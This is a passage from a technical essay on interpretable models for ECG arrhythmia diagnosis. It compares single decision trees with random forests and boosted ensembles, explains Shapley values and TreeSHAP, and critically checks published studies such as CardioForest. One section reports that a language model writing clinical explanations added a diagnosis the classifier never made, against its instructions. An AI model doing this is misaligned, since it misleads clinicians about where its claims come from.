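         │        └─ yes → ventricular rate above 194?
         │                 ├─ yes → tachycardia
         │                 └─ no  → atrial fibrillation or flutter
         └─ no  → RR variation above 15.2%?
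                  ├─ no  → sinus rhythm
                  └─ yes → older than 35?
                           ├─ no  → sinus rhythm
                           └─ yes → four more splits, mostly leading to
                                    atrial fibrillation or flutter
```

The patient in the earlier example has a heart rate of 78 and very irregular RR intervals, with a variation of about 26%. If the patient is 70, the tree will probably report atrial fibrillation or flutter, but at 30 it reports sinus rhythm, however irregular the beats are. Rieg and colleagues explain the age split by noting, correctly, that healthy young people's heartbeats vary more. But the tree will also miss atrial fibrillation in any patient of 35 or under whose ventricular rate is between about 59 and 100. It will miss atrial flutter at any age if the ventricles beat regularly at, say, 75 a minute.

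A cardiologist could find both flaws in a few minutes by reading the tree, without testing it on any patients. This is the best support the study offers for interpretable models, although its authors do not make the argument.

The tree correctly classified 1,982 (93.7%) of the 2,116 patients held out of training. The study's headline figure, a balanced accuracy of 95.35%, averages sensitivity and specificity over the four groups. The tree did worst on atrial fibrillation and flutter, finding 369 of 440 cases and labelling 42 of the others as tachycardia.

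The task suited a small tree because heart rate largely defines bradycardia and tachycardia. The tree's first threshold, 59 beats per minute, is close to the textbook limit of 60 for bradycardia. No split uses the width or shape of the QRS complex, so the tree could not tell one wide-complex tachycardia from another. The test patients also came from the same database as the training patients.

### What a forest keeps and what it loses

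Rieg and colleagues gave the same features to a random forest and XGBoost, which reached balanced accuracies of 96.00% and 95.92%. The gain over the single tree is less than one percentage point, about as large as the variation between runs. The researchers class both ensembles as black boxes, so the study does not support advocates of tree ensembles who might cite it to show that their models are readable.

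The path through a single tree is the complete reason for its answer. If a patient's ventricular rate is 130 and the RR variation is 22%, the tree outputs atrial fibrillation or flutter because the rhythm is irregular and the rate is high but no higher than 194. If 620 trees in a forest of 1,000 vote for atrial fibrillation, their paths test different features against different thresholds, and no single path determines the diagnosis. With gradient boosting, the parts mean even less on their own. A split that adds 0.03 to the log-odds when the QRS exceeds 130 ms can't be read as a medical rule because it only adjusts a running total.

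A doctor who wants to know why such an ensemble made a prediction needs a post-hoc explanation that summarizes it, often a list of Shapley values, which credit each feature with a share of the prediction. The specialists in the Copenhagen study also read a list of up to ten features rather than the random forest itself.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies how hard it is to explain ensembles. It uses complexity theory, which describes how fast the work of a computation grows with the size of the problem. Under standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP, explaining an ensemble is intractable even if each model in it has a small fixed size. Using fewer trees helps much more than using smaller ones, since an algorithm can efficiently explain an ensemble with few trees. These results are about computation, though, and an ensemble that a computer can explain efficiently can still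 be far too large for a doctor to read.

There is one kind of large ensemble that stays readable. If every boosted tree has only one split, all the trees that use the same feature can be added together, and the whole model becomes

F(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how much one feature raises or lowers the log-odds of the diagnosis. A cardiologist could check one curve for QRS duration and another for heart rate, even if the curves were built from a thousand trees. But this additive model cannot learn that a long QRS matters more when the heart is beating fast, a kind of combination that deeper trees can represent.

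Ordinary forests still have one advantage over CNNs in that they can use only the features their developers give them. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that picked up on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of equipment rather than disease. A forest that receives only heart rate, QRS duration and PR interval cannot use a label or the look of a particular machine's recordings, except where these distort the measurements.

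The advantage shrinks as the list of features grows. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Arrhythmia Classification*, Marques, Magalhães and colleagues extracted 222 features from single-lead ECGs and describe them as easier to interpret than the raw signal. This is true of some, such as the median PR interval, but 144 are statistics of a wavelet transform, such as skewness and percentiles, which lack the kind of clinical meaning that QRS duration has. The signal-to-noise ratio, which describes the recording rather than the heart, was among the most important features in their best model, an XGBoost ensemble. It may be useful here because one of the four classes is "very noisy", but a doctor would not accept it as a reason for diagnosing an arrhythmia.

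Even a familiar feature name can mislead. In the C5.0 study, the atrial rate comes from the time between P waves. Atrial fibrillation has no P waves, so whatever number the software recorded for those patients was not their atrial rate. Lipton observes that neural networks have an advantage here because they tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs whose meaning is clear. If a forest is built on wavelet statistics, a cardiologist cannot name its parts or follow a path through it to the diagnosis.

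### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin argues that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain black boxes. Some premises of her argument apply better to ECGs than others.

Rudin argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. When data consist of meaningful features, simple models such as logistic regression often do as well as complicated ones. She reasons that many models usually fit a limited amount of data almost equally well, and that a large enough collection of good models probably includes a simple one. The C5.0 study fits this pattern, since even a logistic regression reached a balanced accuracy of 94.51%. But Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters for raw images and sound, and a raw ECG is closer to a sound recording than to a table of features. Her premise therefore supports replacing a forest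 with a small tree more clearly than it supports replacing a CNN with either.

Rudin also argues that an explanation of a black box cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, a user cannot tell when it is wrong. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. Rudin shows saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, where the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as that for "transverse flute". *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve users' understanding and the accuracy of clinicians working with AI. Both could be right, since an imperfect explanation may help on average but mislead in a particular case.

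Black boxes also make it hard to account for facts outside the data. COMPAS does not use the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. A cardiologist can see that Rieg's tree leaves out QRS duration and can check the QRS separately. With a forest, the list of features shows what the model might use, but not how much each feature affected the prediction for a given patient.

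Finally, she argues that complicated models make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain an error. At the same rate, 89% of recordings would have at least one wrong value among 222 ECG features, compared with 5% for the five features in the C5.0 tree. The comparison is rough because errors in ECG measurements tend to occur together, as when one missed R wave spoils every feature that depends on the RR intervals.

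Rudin therefore suggests a possible rule that nobody should deploy a black box for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. She also suggests a weaker rule that anyone introducing a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

### London's reply

In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications and found no consensus on whether medical AI must be explainable. They identify the philosopher Alex John London as a leading opponent of the requirement. He starts with a comparison that Sau and Ng also describe, between unexplained AI and unexplained treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and the mechanism of lithium is still uncertain. Testing justifies such treatments,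 and London considers it more reliable than theories about why they should work. For example, surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a theory about how breast cancer returns, until trials showed that the theory was wrong.

London adds that less accurate models harm patients through missed diagnoses and needless tests. He argues that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless there is good evidence of a benefit that makes up for this harm.

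Critics have disputed each step. Some reject the comparison with lithium, because a doctor who prescribes it knows which facts about the patient she weighed and can withhold it if the patient differs from those in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in a model's training data. She can do so only if the developer publishes the make-up of that data, so their answer supports transparency rather than interpretability. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues against straightforward uses of opaque AI but calls London's point the best objection to its own view.

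Trials of models may also be less informative than trials of drugs. One critic cites a program for diabetic eye disease that outperformed ophthalmologists during training but could not grade many images from a Thai hospital with poor lighting. An ECG program could fail similarly on recordings from unfamiliar equipment. Blackman and Veerapen reply that readable reasons do not guarantee that a model will work elsewhere. For example, the C5.0 tree's 12.6% threshold would be wrong in a hospital whose software often mistakes noise for R waves, even though clinicians could still read it.

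Hatherley and colleagues focus on how accurate readings lead to better health for patients. A doctor has to act on a reading before it can help anyone, and research on aversion to algorithms suggests that experts are more likely to reject a system that seems opaque. A less accurate program that doctors use well could therefore do more good than a more accurate one that they ignore. This is plausible, but it would need evidence from ECG diagnosis, since explanations can also persuade clinicians to accept wrong advice.

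Rudin and London disagree less than their language suggests. Rudin's rule applies when an interpretable model is equally accurate, and London objects to giving up accuracy without evidence that patients benefit. A hospital could follow both. Their main disagreement is over how often a hospital would have to choose between accuracy and interpretability, which should be tested by comparing the models directly.

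### Which models Rudin's argument supports

Rudin groups random forests and boosted trees with deep networks as complex classifiers that simpler models can often match. She recommends much smaller models, such as a list of three rules that uses only age, sex and previous offences and predicts re-arrest about as well as COMPAS. Another is a scoring system with five items, each worth one point or minus one. Doctors already use hundreds of hand-made scores like this. She also approves of additive models.

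For rule lists and trees, she writes the goal as minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where λ is the error a developer would accept to make the model one term smaller. If λ is 0.01, each extra term must remove at least one percentage point of error. The random forest in the C5.0 study gained less than one point of balanced accuracy in total, so thousands of extra splits would be worth having only if λ were almost zero.

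Rudin allows for large models that give short explanations. A bank might have hundreds of conditions for refusing a loan, but any one of them is enough for a refusal, so an applicant who meets one needs to hear only that one. An ECG program could do the same, with "irregular RR intervals and no P waves" as one of many sufficient grounds for reporting atrial fibrillation. A forest does not work this way, because each path through a tree contributes only one vote, which is not enough to decide the diagnosis.

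People build forests to reduce the instability of single trees, but Rudin considers that instability useful. If many small trees are about equally accurate, a cardiologist can choose the one that makes the most sense, and might well reject a tree that never detects atrial fibrillation in a 30-year-old with a normal heart rate.

Rudin's approved list includes a type of neural network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images stored as typical examples, then adds up the similarities to reach its answer. These networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. An ECG version could show a doctor the stored beat that a new beat resembles, and that comparison would be part of the calculation rather than an explanation added afterwards. Rudin's argument could therefore be a reason to prefer a specially designed network to an ordinary forest.

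London's argument can support a forest, but only for its accuracy. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Breiman, the inventor of random forests, defended algorithmic models that treat the process behind the data as unknown. By London's argument, a hospital should use a forest if it outperforms a small tree in proper tests, and a CNN if the CNN then outperforms the forest.

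## How a tree ensemble's prediction is explained

Doctors can't read through a thousand trees, so the second premise, that clinicians can see a tree ensemble's reasons, depends on how well a short summary represents the model. Global summaries rank the features by their importance across all patients. A doctor at the bedside needs a local summary, which shows how much each feature contributed to a single patient's prediction.

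### Ranking features across all patients

Split-based importance scores each feature by how much its splits reduced impurity during training. In the earlier example, a threshold on RMSSD lowered the impurity of a group of recordings from 0.32 to about 0.18, so RMSSD would get a credit of about 0.14 for this split. The software adds up each feature's credits over every split in every tree, usually giving more weight to splits that sort more recordings. This takes almost no extra computation, because the algorithm already calculated the reductions to choose the splits. But the credit also depends on where in a tree the feature appears. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) show in *Explainable AI for Trees* that a feature's score can go down as a model comes to rely on it more.

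Permutation importance measures how far a trained model's accuracy falls when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients, so that each patient gets someone else's pNN50, for example. Overlapping features such as pNN50 and RMSSD can both look unimportant, because the trees can still recognise an irregular rhythm from one when only the other is shuffled. Shuffling also creates impossible combinations of values, such as an RMSSD of 11 ms in a patient whose successive intervals all differ by more than 50 ms.

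A global ranking of features cannot explain an individual prediction. QRS duration may be the most important feature overall but have contributed little to one patient's atrial fibrillation alarm.

### Dividing one prediction among the features

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the payout. The invented example below shows how a small tree sorts 1,200 recordings. The last number in each row is the predicted risk of atrial fibrillation.

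```
Irregular rhythm?
├─ yes (240) → P waves absent?
│              ├─ yes (90)  → 0.90
│              └─ no (150)  → 0.10
└─ no (960)  → P waves absent?
               ├─ yes (160) → 0.15
               └─ no (800)  → 0.00
```

For a patient with an irregular rhythm and no P waves, the prediction is 0.90. When neither feature is known, the estimate is 0.10, the average over all recordings. Knowing only that the rhythm is irregular raises the estimate to 0.40, and knowing only that P waves are absent raises it to 0.30. Each feature's credit depends on which feature is added first, and its Shapley value is the average of its credit over both orders.

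| Order | Credit for irregular rhythm | Credit for absent P waves |
|---|---|---|
| Rhythm first | 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 | 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50 |
| P waves first | 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.45 | 0.35 |

The two shares add up to 0.80, the difference between 0.10 and 0.90. On their own, the features would raise the risk by 0.30 and 0.20. The other 0.30 arises only when they occur together, and the Shapley value assigns half of it to each. Lundberg and colleagues also offer "interaction values", which show this joint effect separately. A cardiologist might prefer these because missing P waves mean much more when the rhythm is irregular.

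For M features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the expected prediction when only the features in S are known. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With two features, the fraction is always one half.

An earlier shortcut, the Saabas method, follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each split with the change it produces. In this example it stops at the first row of the table, so it gives P waves more credit merely because the tree asks about them second. Shapley values avoid this by averaging. Once someone has fixed v, they are also the only shares that have three properties at once:

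- The shares and the starting value add up to the prediction.
- If a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, its share does not fall.
- A feature that never changes v gets zero.

### What TreeSHAP computes exactly

The Shapley formula soon becomes too long to calculate directly as the number of features grows. One model that Lundberg and colleagues explained predicts kidney failure from 333 features, which form 2³³³ possible sets, a number with 101 digits. For most models, software therefore has to estimate Shapley values by sampling.

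Trees allow a shortcut, which Lundberg and colleagues call Tree SHAP (usually written TreeSHAP). An endpoint five splits down depends on at most five features, so the other 328 cannot affect whether a patient reaches it. The algorithm goes down each tree, tracking what proportion of the feature sets of each size would lead to each endpoint, and then adds up the results over all the trees. The work grows with TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of endpoints in a tree and D the greatest depth. For the kidney model, with 2,300 trees up to five splits deep, TLD² is about 1.8 million. Lundberg and colleagues checked the results against the long calculation on thousands of small random models.

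"Exact" means that TreeSHAP evaluates the formula without sampling error. But the formula depends on v, and a tree has no built-in prediction for a patient whose rhythm is unknown. By default, when a tree splits on an unknown feature, TreeSHAP follows both branches and weights them by the number of training recordings in each. In the example, the value for absent P waves alone is (240/1,200) × 0.90 + (960/1,200) × 0.15 = 0.30. This assumes a 20% chance of an irregular rhythm. However, 36% of the 250 recordings without P waves are irregular, and the average prediction across all 250 is 0.42. Using 0.42 instead of 0.30 makes absent P waves the more important feature.

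TreeSHAP also has an option that fills in unknown features from a chosen set of background recordings. Each choice gives different shares for the same patient and the same prediction of 0.90:

| What stands in for the unknown feature | Irregular rhythm | Absent P waves |
|---|---|---|
| Branch sizes in this tree (TreeSHAP's default) | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Branch sizes in an equivalent tree that asks about P waves first | 0.32 | 0.48 |
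| Recordings that match the patient on the known feature | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Values from all 1,200 recordings | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Values from the recordings with an irregular rhythm and P waves | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The second row is the hardest to reconcile with the word "exact", because the two trees give every patient the same prediction but get different explanations. The last row makes sense because irregularity cannot account for the difference between this patient and background patients who all have an irregular rhythm. Comparing the patient with that background answers the reasonable clinical question of why the program reported atrial fibrillation rather than another irregular rhythm. A chart of SHAP values should therefore state which background the software used.

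The units of the shares also depend on the type of ensemble. A random forest usually averages probabilities, so its shares are in percentage points. Boosted trees add up log-odds, so their shares are usually in log-odds. For example, *A Multimodal and Explainable Machine Learning Approach to Diagnosing Multi-Class Ejection Fraction* (Ning, Ma and colleagues, 2026) computed SHAP values on XGBoost's raw score, before its conversion into a probability. On that scale, a share of +1 raises a 10% probability to 23% and a 50% probability to 73%. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way to convert these shares exactly into probabilities, although the option with background recordings can explain the probability directly.

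### A forest needs a post-hoc explanation too

Ning and colleagues treat SHAP as a post-hoc explanation and do not present XGBoost as explainable in itself. Advocates of trees therefore cannot dismiss a CNN's explanations just because a separate method produces them. Trees can offer fast calculation of SHAP values without sampling error, and a list of features that may have clinical names.

The *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) objects to calling such a list transparent. Its example is a TreeSHAP explanation that breaks a mortality score of 4 into 2.5 + 0.5 + 3 − 2, with a named feature for each number. If a user doesn't know why the second feature is worth 0.5, or why adding these numbers makes medical sense, the explanation is a black box too. This criticism of the numbers is fair, but a doctor can still use a feature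 name such as "absent P waves" to decide what to check on the trace.

Lundberg and colleagues also challenge the idea that simpler models are always easier to interpret. Using real data with 79 features, they simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. As they made the effect of body mass index more U-shaped, a logistic regression began to use irrelevant features that varied with age and weight, while boosted trees kept to the two correct ones. A readable model can therefore give a misleading picture of the disease if it can't fit the shape of the real relationship. Rudin could reply that a small tree or an additive model could also fit a U-shape.

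SHAP explanations are useful to developers even if doctors never see them. In a model that predicted how long operations would take, Lundberg and colleagues used SHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. The feature for atrial fibrillation improved the predictions at first but later made them worse, because new technology and staffing had changed how long ablations took. Developers could not have identified the feature responsible from the total error alone.

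### Overlapping features, corrections and causes

Suppose a model receives the QRS onset, the QRS end and the QRS duration. Duration is the end minus the onset, so there is no uniquely correct way to divide the credit among them. If the trees split only on duration, it gets all the credit, say 0.30. If they split on all three, each may get 0.10 and rank below an unrelated feature with 0.15, although the width of the QRS matters just as much as before. Adding up the shares of related features is more reliable than ranking them one by one.

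Ning and colleagues drew 20 random resamples of their test patients and found that the most stable features ranked in the top ten in 95% to 100% of the resamples. They used the same model each time, however, and a retrained model might divide the credit among overlapping features differently.

In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with suppressor variables, which are features that carry no information about the diagnosis themselves but help the model remove unrelated variation from another feature. The QT interval, for example, shortens when the heart beats faster. If a drug lengthens the QT and has no effect on heart rate, a good model for detecting the drug will still use heart rate to correct the QT. SHAP may then assign importance to heart rate. This describes the model correctly, but a doctor could wrongly conclude that the drug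 changes heart rate, or reject a sound model for relying on a feature that seems irrelevant. Haufe and colleagues report the same problem in permutation importance and many other methods, though for Shapley values it can depend on the choice of v. The weights of a simple linear model also have this problem, so choosing a readable model does not avoid it.

Even an informative feature need not be a cause. In *Explainable machine learning for neoplasms diagnosis via electrocardiograms*, Lopez Alcaraz, Haverkamp and Strodthoff (2024) trained XGBoost to detect cancers from eight ECG measurements, age and sex. For lung cancer, the AUROC was 0.80, and 0.77 on patients from a South Korean hospital. A short QT interval raised the predicted risk of nearly every tumour they studied. This doesn't show that lengthening the QT interval would prevent cancer, and the researchers warn that the model may partly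 be detecting the effects of cancer treatment on the heart. It is easier to mistake a predictor for a cause when the prediction concerns the heart itself, as with the Kyoto participants who wanted to shorten the P wave.

### The formal criticism

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that Shapley values can mislead even when they are exact. In the paper's logic-based definition, a set of features is sufficient if fixing them at the patient's values guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A feature is relevant if it belongs to a sufficient set in which every feature is needed, and irrelevant otherwise. In the C5.0 tree, for instance, ventricular and atrial rates both below about 59 guarantee "sinus bradycardia", so the patient's age is irrelevant to that prediction. According to the paper, an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value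 than a relevant one, and a relevant feature can get zero.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, use a tree with three features, each 0 or 1, and four classes numbered 0 to 3. Whenever the first feature is 1, the output is class 1. When it is 0, the output depends on the other two:

| Second and third features | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
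| Class if the first feature is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Class if the first feature is 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

For the case 1, 0, 0, only the first feature is relevant. But if all eight combinations of feature values are equally likely, its Shapley value is the smallest in magnitude, at −0.04, compared with −0.17 for the second feature and −0.29 for the third.

This example is less convincing than it appears, because the calculation averages the class numbers as if class 3 were three times class 1. ECG studies normally explain the score for one class at a time. If the output is 1 for class 1 and 0 for the others, the first feature gets 0.5 and the other two get 0. The criticism still holds, because *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. The paper does not establish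 how common such functions are.

One defence is that the two methods measure different things. A Shapley value averages over states of partial knowledge, including some in which the decisive feature is still unknown and the other features do change the expected output. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that a feature that can neither secure nor alter the prediction should get no credit, because people who see the credit will look in the wrong place. They also prove that the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. They are right if a doctor wants to know what would have changed the reading. But their own standard is very strict, because the guarantee must hold for every combination of the remaining features. In an ECG program, these could include impossible combinations, such as a QRS complex that ends before it begins.

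The critics have since softened their position. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) called the whole concept, and any tool based on it, fundamentally flawed. *The Explanation Game* (2025) instead attributes the problem to the usual choice of v and proposes corrected SHAP scores. One v that would meet the objection equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise, because irrelevant features would then always get a score of zero. However, checking such a guarantee for a large ensemble can take far longer than running TreeSHAP.

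### SHAP on recordings of atrial fibrillation

In *An Interpretable Hand-Crafted Feature-Based Model for Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, Rouhi, Clausel and colleagues (2021) compared split-based importance, permutation importance and SHAP on about 8,500 single-lead recordings from a handheld device, classified as atrial fibrillation, normal rhythm, other rhythms or noise. They computed 56 features and got their best results from a random forest. The three methods ranked the features similarly. The proportion of RR intervals with large variations and the percentage of intervals in short runs were near the top of all three rankings. This is reassuring, because both features reflect how irregular the rhythm is, which a cardiologist would also look for.

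The team then added features one at a time in the order of each ranking. With SHAP's order, the forest's F1, averaged over the four classes, peaked at 0.746 with 28 features. It peaked at 0.745 with 41 features in the split-based order, and at 0.744 with all 56 in the permutation order. Rouhi and colleagues take this as proof that SHAP is more reliable. The scores are so close that the position of each peak could be chance, but halving the number of features without lowering F1 is still useful. A CNN from an earlier study scored 0.742 on the same database.

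The paper also claims that SHAP handles overlapping features well, which is harder to accept. The 56 features include the QT interval and four corrected versions of it. If the classifier performs well on the shortlisted features, the ranking found enough information, but it may still have divided the credit incorrectly among these five QT measures.

Rouhi and colleagues compared SHAP with LIME on individual recordings. LIME slightly alters a patient's features many times and fits a simple linear model to the resulting predictions. The two methods mostly identified the same features as important but ranked them differently. In one comparison, SHAP ranked the feature for large RR variations first, while LIME ranked it third. The researchers prefer SHAP, but they had no independent test of which local explanation was better and acknowledge that such explanations are difficult to validate.

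One of their SHAP charts explains the forest's 95% probability for a recording of atrial fibrillation. The two irregularity features pushed the probability up, while the median PR interval pushed it down. Like the atrial rate in the C5.0 tree, this PR interval cannot be a real measurement, because atrial fibrillation has no P waves. A SHAP value can therefore correctly describe a feature's effect on the prediction and still make no sense to a cardiologist as a reason. Named features have the advantage that a careful reader might spot the problem, though a hurried one might take the PR interval as real evidence against the diagnosis.

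Despite its plausible feature ranking, the 28-feature forest missed 219 of 738 recordings of atrial fibrillation, classifying 167 of those 219 as "other rhythm".

### Twelve cardiologists rate the explanations

Khalid and colleagues turned SHAP values into written reports. Their LightGBM model labels a heartbeat with a confidence score, and a TreeSHAP-style method calculates how much each of the 40 features contributed to the label. A large language model then receives the name, measured value and contribution of the most influential features and writes a short explanation for the clinician. In one example, the label was "anomaly" with 92% confidence, and the report attributed it mainly to a QRS duration of 162 ms and an inverted T wave.

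Twelve cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal beats and rated five statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of the normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of the abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The report increases trust in the prediction | 11 of 12 |
| It provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| I would be comfortable using it as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

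This directly supports the idea that cardiologists like explanations made of familiar measurements. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share whose trust increased is wide, from 61.5% to 99.8%. The survey also did not compare these reports with a CNN's explanations, or with equally fluent text that did not reflect the model.

More importantly, the cardiologists rated the explanations instead of reading ECGs with and without them, so the study did not measure whether the explanations improved diagnosis. Khalid and colleagues acknowledge that their survey assessed only perceived clarity, trust and usefulness. Both examples printed in the paper are correct predictions. If the reports also raised trust in wrong predictions, the cardiologists could give the same high ratings and still miss more arrhythmias.

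Another risk is that the language model adds a diagnosis the classifier did not make. It was instructed to use only the SHAP evidence and not to add unsupported diagnoses. The classifier had labelled the abnormal beat only as an "anomaly", but the report called the findings strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction, an early beat that starts in the ventricles. That diagnosis fits a wide QRS and an inverted T wave, but the cardiologists could not tell from the text which parts came from the classifier and which from the language model's general medical knowledge.

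## A published case: the CardioForest classifier for wide-complex tachycardia

CardioForest is a random forest that Chakma and colleagues built to detect wide-complex tachycardia, and their paper makes nearly the whole argument for tree ensembles. They posted a preprint in 2025 and published a longer journal version in January 2026. Both versions present SHAP charts, which show how much each feature contributed to a prediction, as the remedy for clinicians' distrust of CNNs.

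### The model and its results

The data come from MIMIC-IV-ECG, a public database of 800,035 ten-second, 12-lead ECGs from 161,352 patients at one academic medical centre. CardioForest never receives the signal itself. Its inputs are ten numbers that the ECG machines had already measured:

- the RR interval
- the start and end of the P wave
- the start, end and duration of the QRS complex
- the end of the T wave
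- the electrical axis (the average direction of the activation) of the P wave, the QRS and the T wave

The forest has 1,000 trees, each up to 20 splits deep, and it sorts every ECG into "wide-complex tachycardia" or "normal". Chakma and colleagues report averages from ten-fold cross-validation, in which a model trains on nine tenths of the data and faces the remaining tenth, ten times over. Accuracy was 95.19%, recall (another name for sensitivity) 78.42%, precision 95.26% and AUROC 0.889. So the forest missed more than one case in five, but about 19 in 20 of its alarms were right. It also outscored three boosted ensembles:

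| Model | Trees | Greatest depth | Share of features on offer | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CardioForest | 1,000 | 20 | 60% | 95.2% | 0.86 | 0.889 |
| Gradient boosting | 3 | 2 | 30% | 92.5% | 0.75 | 0.877 |
| XGBoost | 10 | 2 | 20% | 88.4% | 0.59 | 0.859 |
| LightGBM | 5 | 1 | 10% | 84.3% | 0.44 | 0.782 |

They make three practical claims for the model. It needs only measurements that ECG machines already produce, so a hospital doesn't need equipment to process raw signals. It processes an ECG in 8.3 milliseconds, or about 120 a second, while a busy emergency department records five to ten a minute. Cardiologists can see from the SHAP charts why it flagged a patient, which should make them more willing to trust it. They therefore call the model "clinically validated" and "deployment-ready" in the abstract.

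The claim about speed is plausible, but the study offers no direct evidence for the claim about trust, because it reports no test in which clinicians used the model or rated its explanations. Chakma and colleagues also list limitations that fit poorly with their abstract. They say the model still needs testing at other hospitals and on other devices, randomised trials, and studies of live use in emergency departments. They also want a later version to distinguish ventricular tachycardia from supraventricular tachycardia with aberrancy, which CardioForest does not attempt.

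### Weak rivals and a missing CNN

Chakma and colleagues argue against CNNs but did not train one. They compare CardioForest's 95.19% accuracy with the 93% that Chow and colleagues reported for a deep-learning model in 2024, and say they surpassed it by 2.2 points. The two figures come from different patients and different labels, so the difference is weak evidence that CardioForest is better. Chow's model also had a sensitivity of 91.9%, well above CardioForest's 78.4%. Chakma and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with a boosted model by Li and colleagues, which had the harder task of distinguishing ventricular from supraventricular tachycardia.

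The comparison with other tree ensembles uses the same data, but those ensembles had only three, five and ten trees. The boosted kidney model that Lundberg and colleagues explained had 2,300. Chakma and colleagues say that a grid search found these settings to be the best for each method, and that boosting needs fewer trees than a forest. But they also describe XGBoost and LightGBM as underfitting, meaning that the models were too simple for the data, and adding trees usually corrects this.

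Even so, the three-tree model sometimes did exactly as well as the forest. In four of the ten tests, Chakma and colleagues report in their preprint that the two models had the same accuracy, balanced accuracy, precision, recall and F1 to four decimal places. The models must have missed the same number of cases and raised the same number of false alarms, and most likely they flagged the same ECGs. A model with at most nine splits can only use a very simple rule, so the forest was probably using that rule too.

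The rule probably depends on QRS duration. At each split, the three-tree model could consider only three of the ten features, chosen at random, so the chance that none of its trees could use QRS duration at the first split is 0.7³, or 34%. Its accuracy was below 90% in three of the ten tests and at least 93% in the other seven, about what we would expect if it did well whenever at least one tree could split on QRS duration first.

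The forest may also be much simpler than "1,000 trees, 20 deep" suggests. Chakma and colleagues pruned each tree with a penalty of 0.01 per endpoint, which works like Rudin's λ. After the first two or three splits, few branches are likely to reduce error enough to outweigh the penalty.

### Checking the arithmetic

Chakma and colleagues report that 15.46% of the records show wide-complex tachycardia. A program that labelled every record "normal" would then be right 84.5% of the time, so an accuracy of 95% is less impressive than it sounds, and LightGBM's 84.3% would be slightly worse than that baseline.

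They put the forest's specificity at 95.2%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so their other figures give

specificity = 2 × 88.76% − 78.42% = 99.1%

Among 1,000 ECGs, 845 of them normal, a specificity of 95.2% means about 41 false alarms, and 99.1% means about 8. The lower figure may be an error, since it is almost the same as the precision. The journal version also reports a positive predictive value of 86.3% at the default threshold, although the abstract reports 95.26% for the same measure.

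The share of positive records doesn't fit either. Accuracy is a weighted average of sensitivity and specificity, and the weights are the shares of positive and negative records, so anyone can work backwards from the published results:

share positive = (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity) = (99.1 − 95.2) / (99.1 − 78.4) ≈ 19%

In the first test, the results for all four models imply that between 19.5% and 19.6% of records were positive, so rounding does not explain the difference from 15.46%. If 19% were positive, a forest with this recall and precision would flag about 15.5% of all records. The 15.46% figure may therefore be the share that CardioForest flagged, although Chakma and colleagues also give it as the share of positive labels in the whole database. If 19% of records are positive, a classifier that always answered "normal" would be 81% accurate.

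The amount of data is also unclear. The abstract mentions 800,000 recordings, but the text describes a random sample without giving its size, and the chart of the model's predictions covers 25,000. All 40 accuracies in the results table are multiples of 0.0002, which is what test sets of 5,000 records would produce. That is a fifth of 25,000, whereas ten-fold cross-validation would test on a tenth at a time. The share of positives also varies from test to test, which proper stratified folds would prevent. The ten tests look more like ten random splits than ten-fold cross-validation, though this would not bias the results much. A bigger worry is that the database has about five ECGs per patient, and the paper does not mention keeping each patient's recordings together in either the training set or the test set.

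CardioForest's AUROC (0.8886) nearly equals its balanced accuracy (0.8876), which also supports the idea of a simple rule. The two measures are equal for any program that answers only yes or no, so CardioForest's probabilities add almost nothing to the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Among the ECGs it classified as normal, its scores barely separated the missed cases from the true negatives.

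### A tachycardia detector that hardly uses the heart rate

A model that had learned the definition of wide-complex tachycardia should need both the QRS duration and the heart rate, which it could get from the RR interval.

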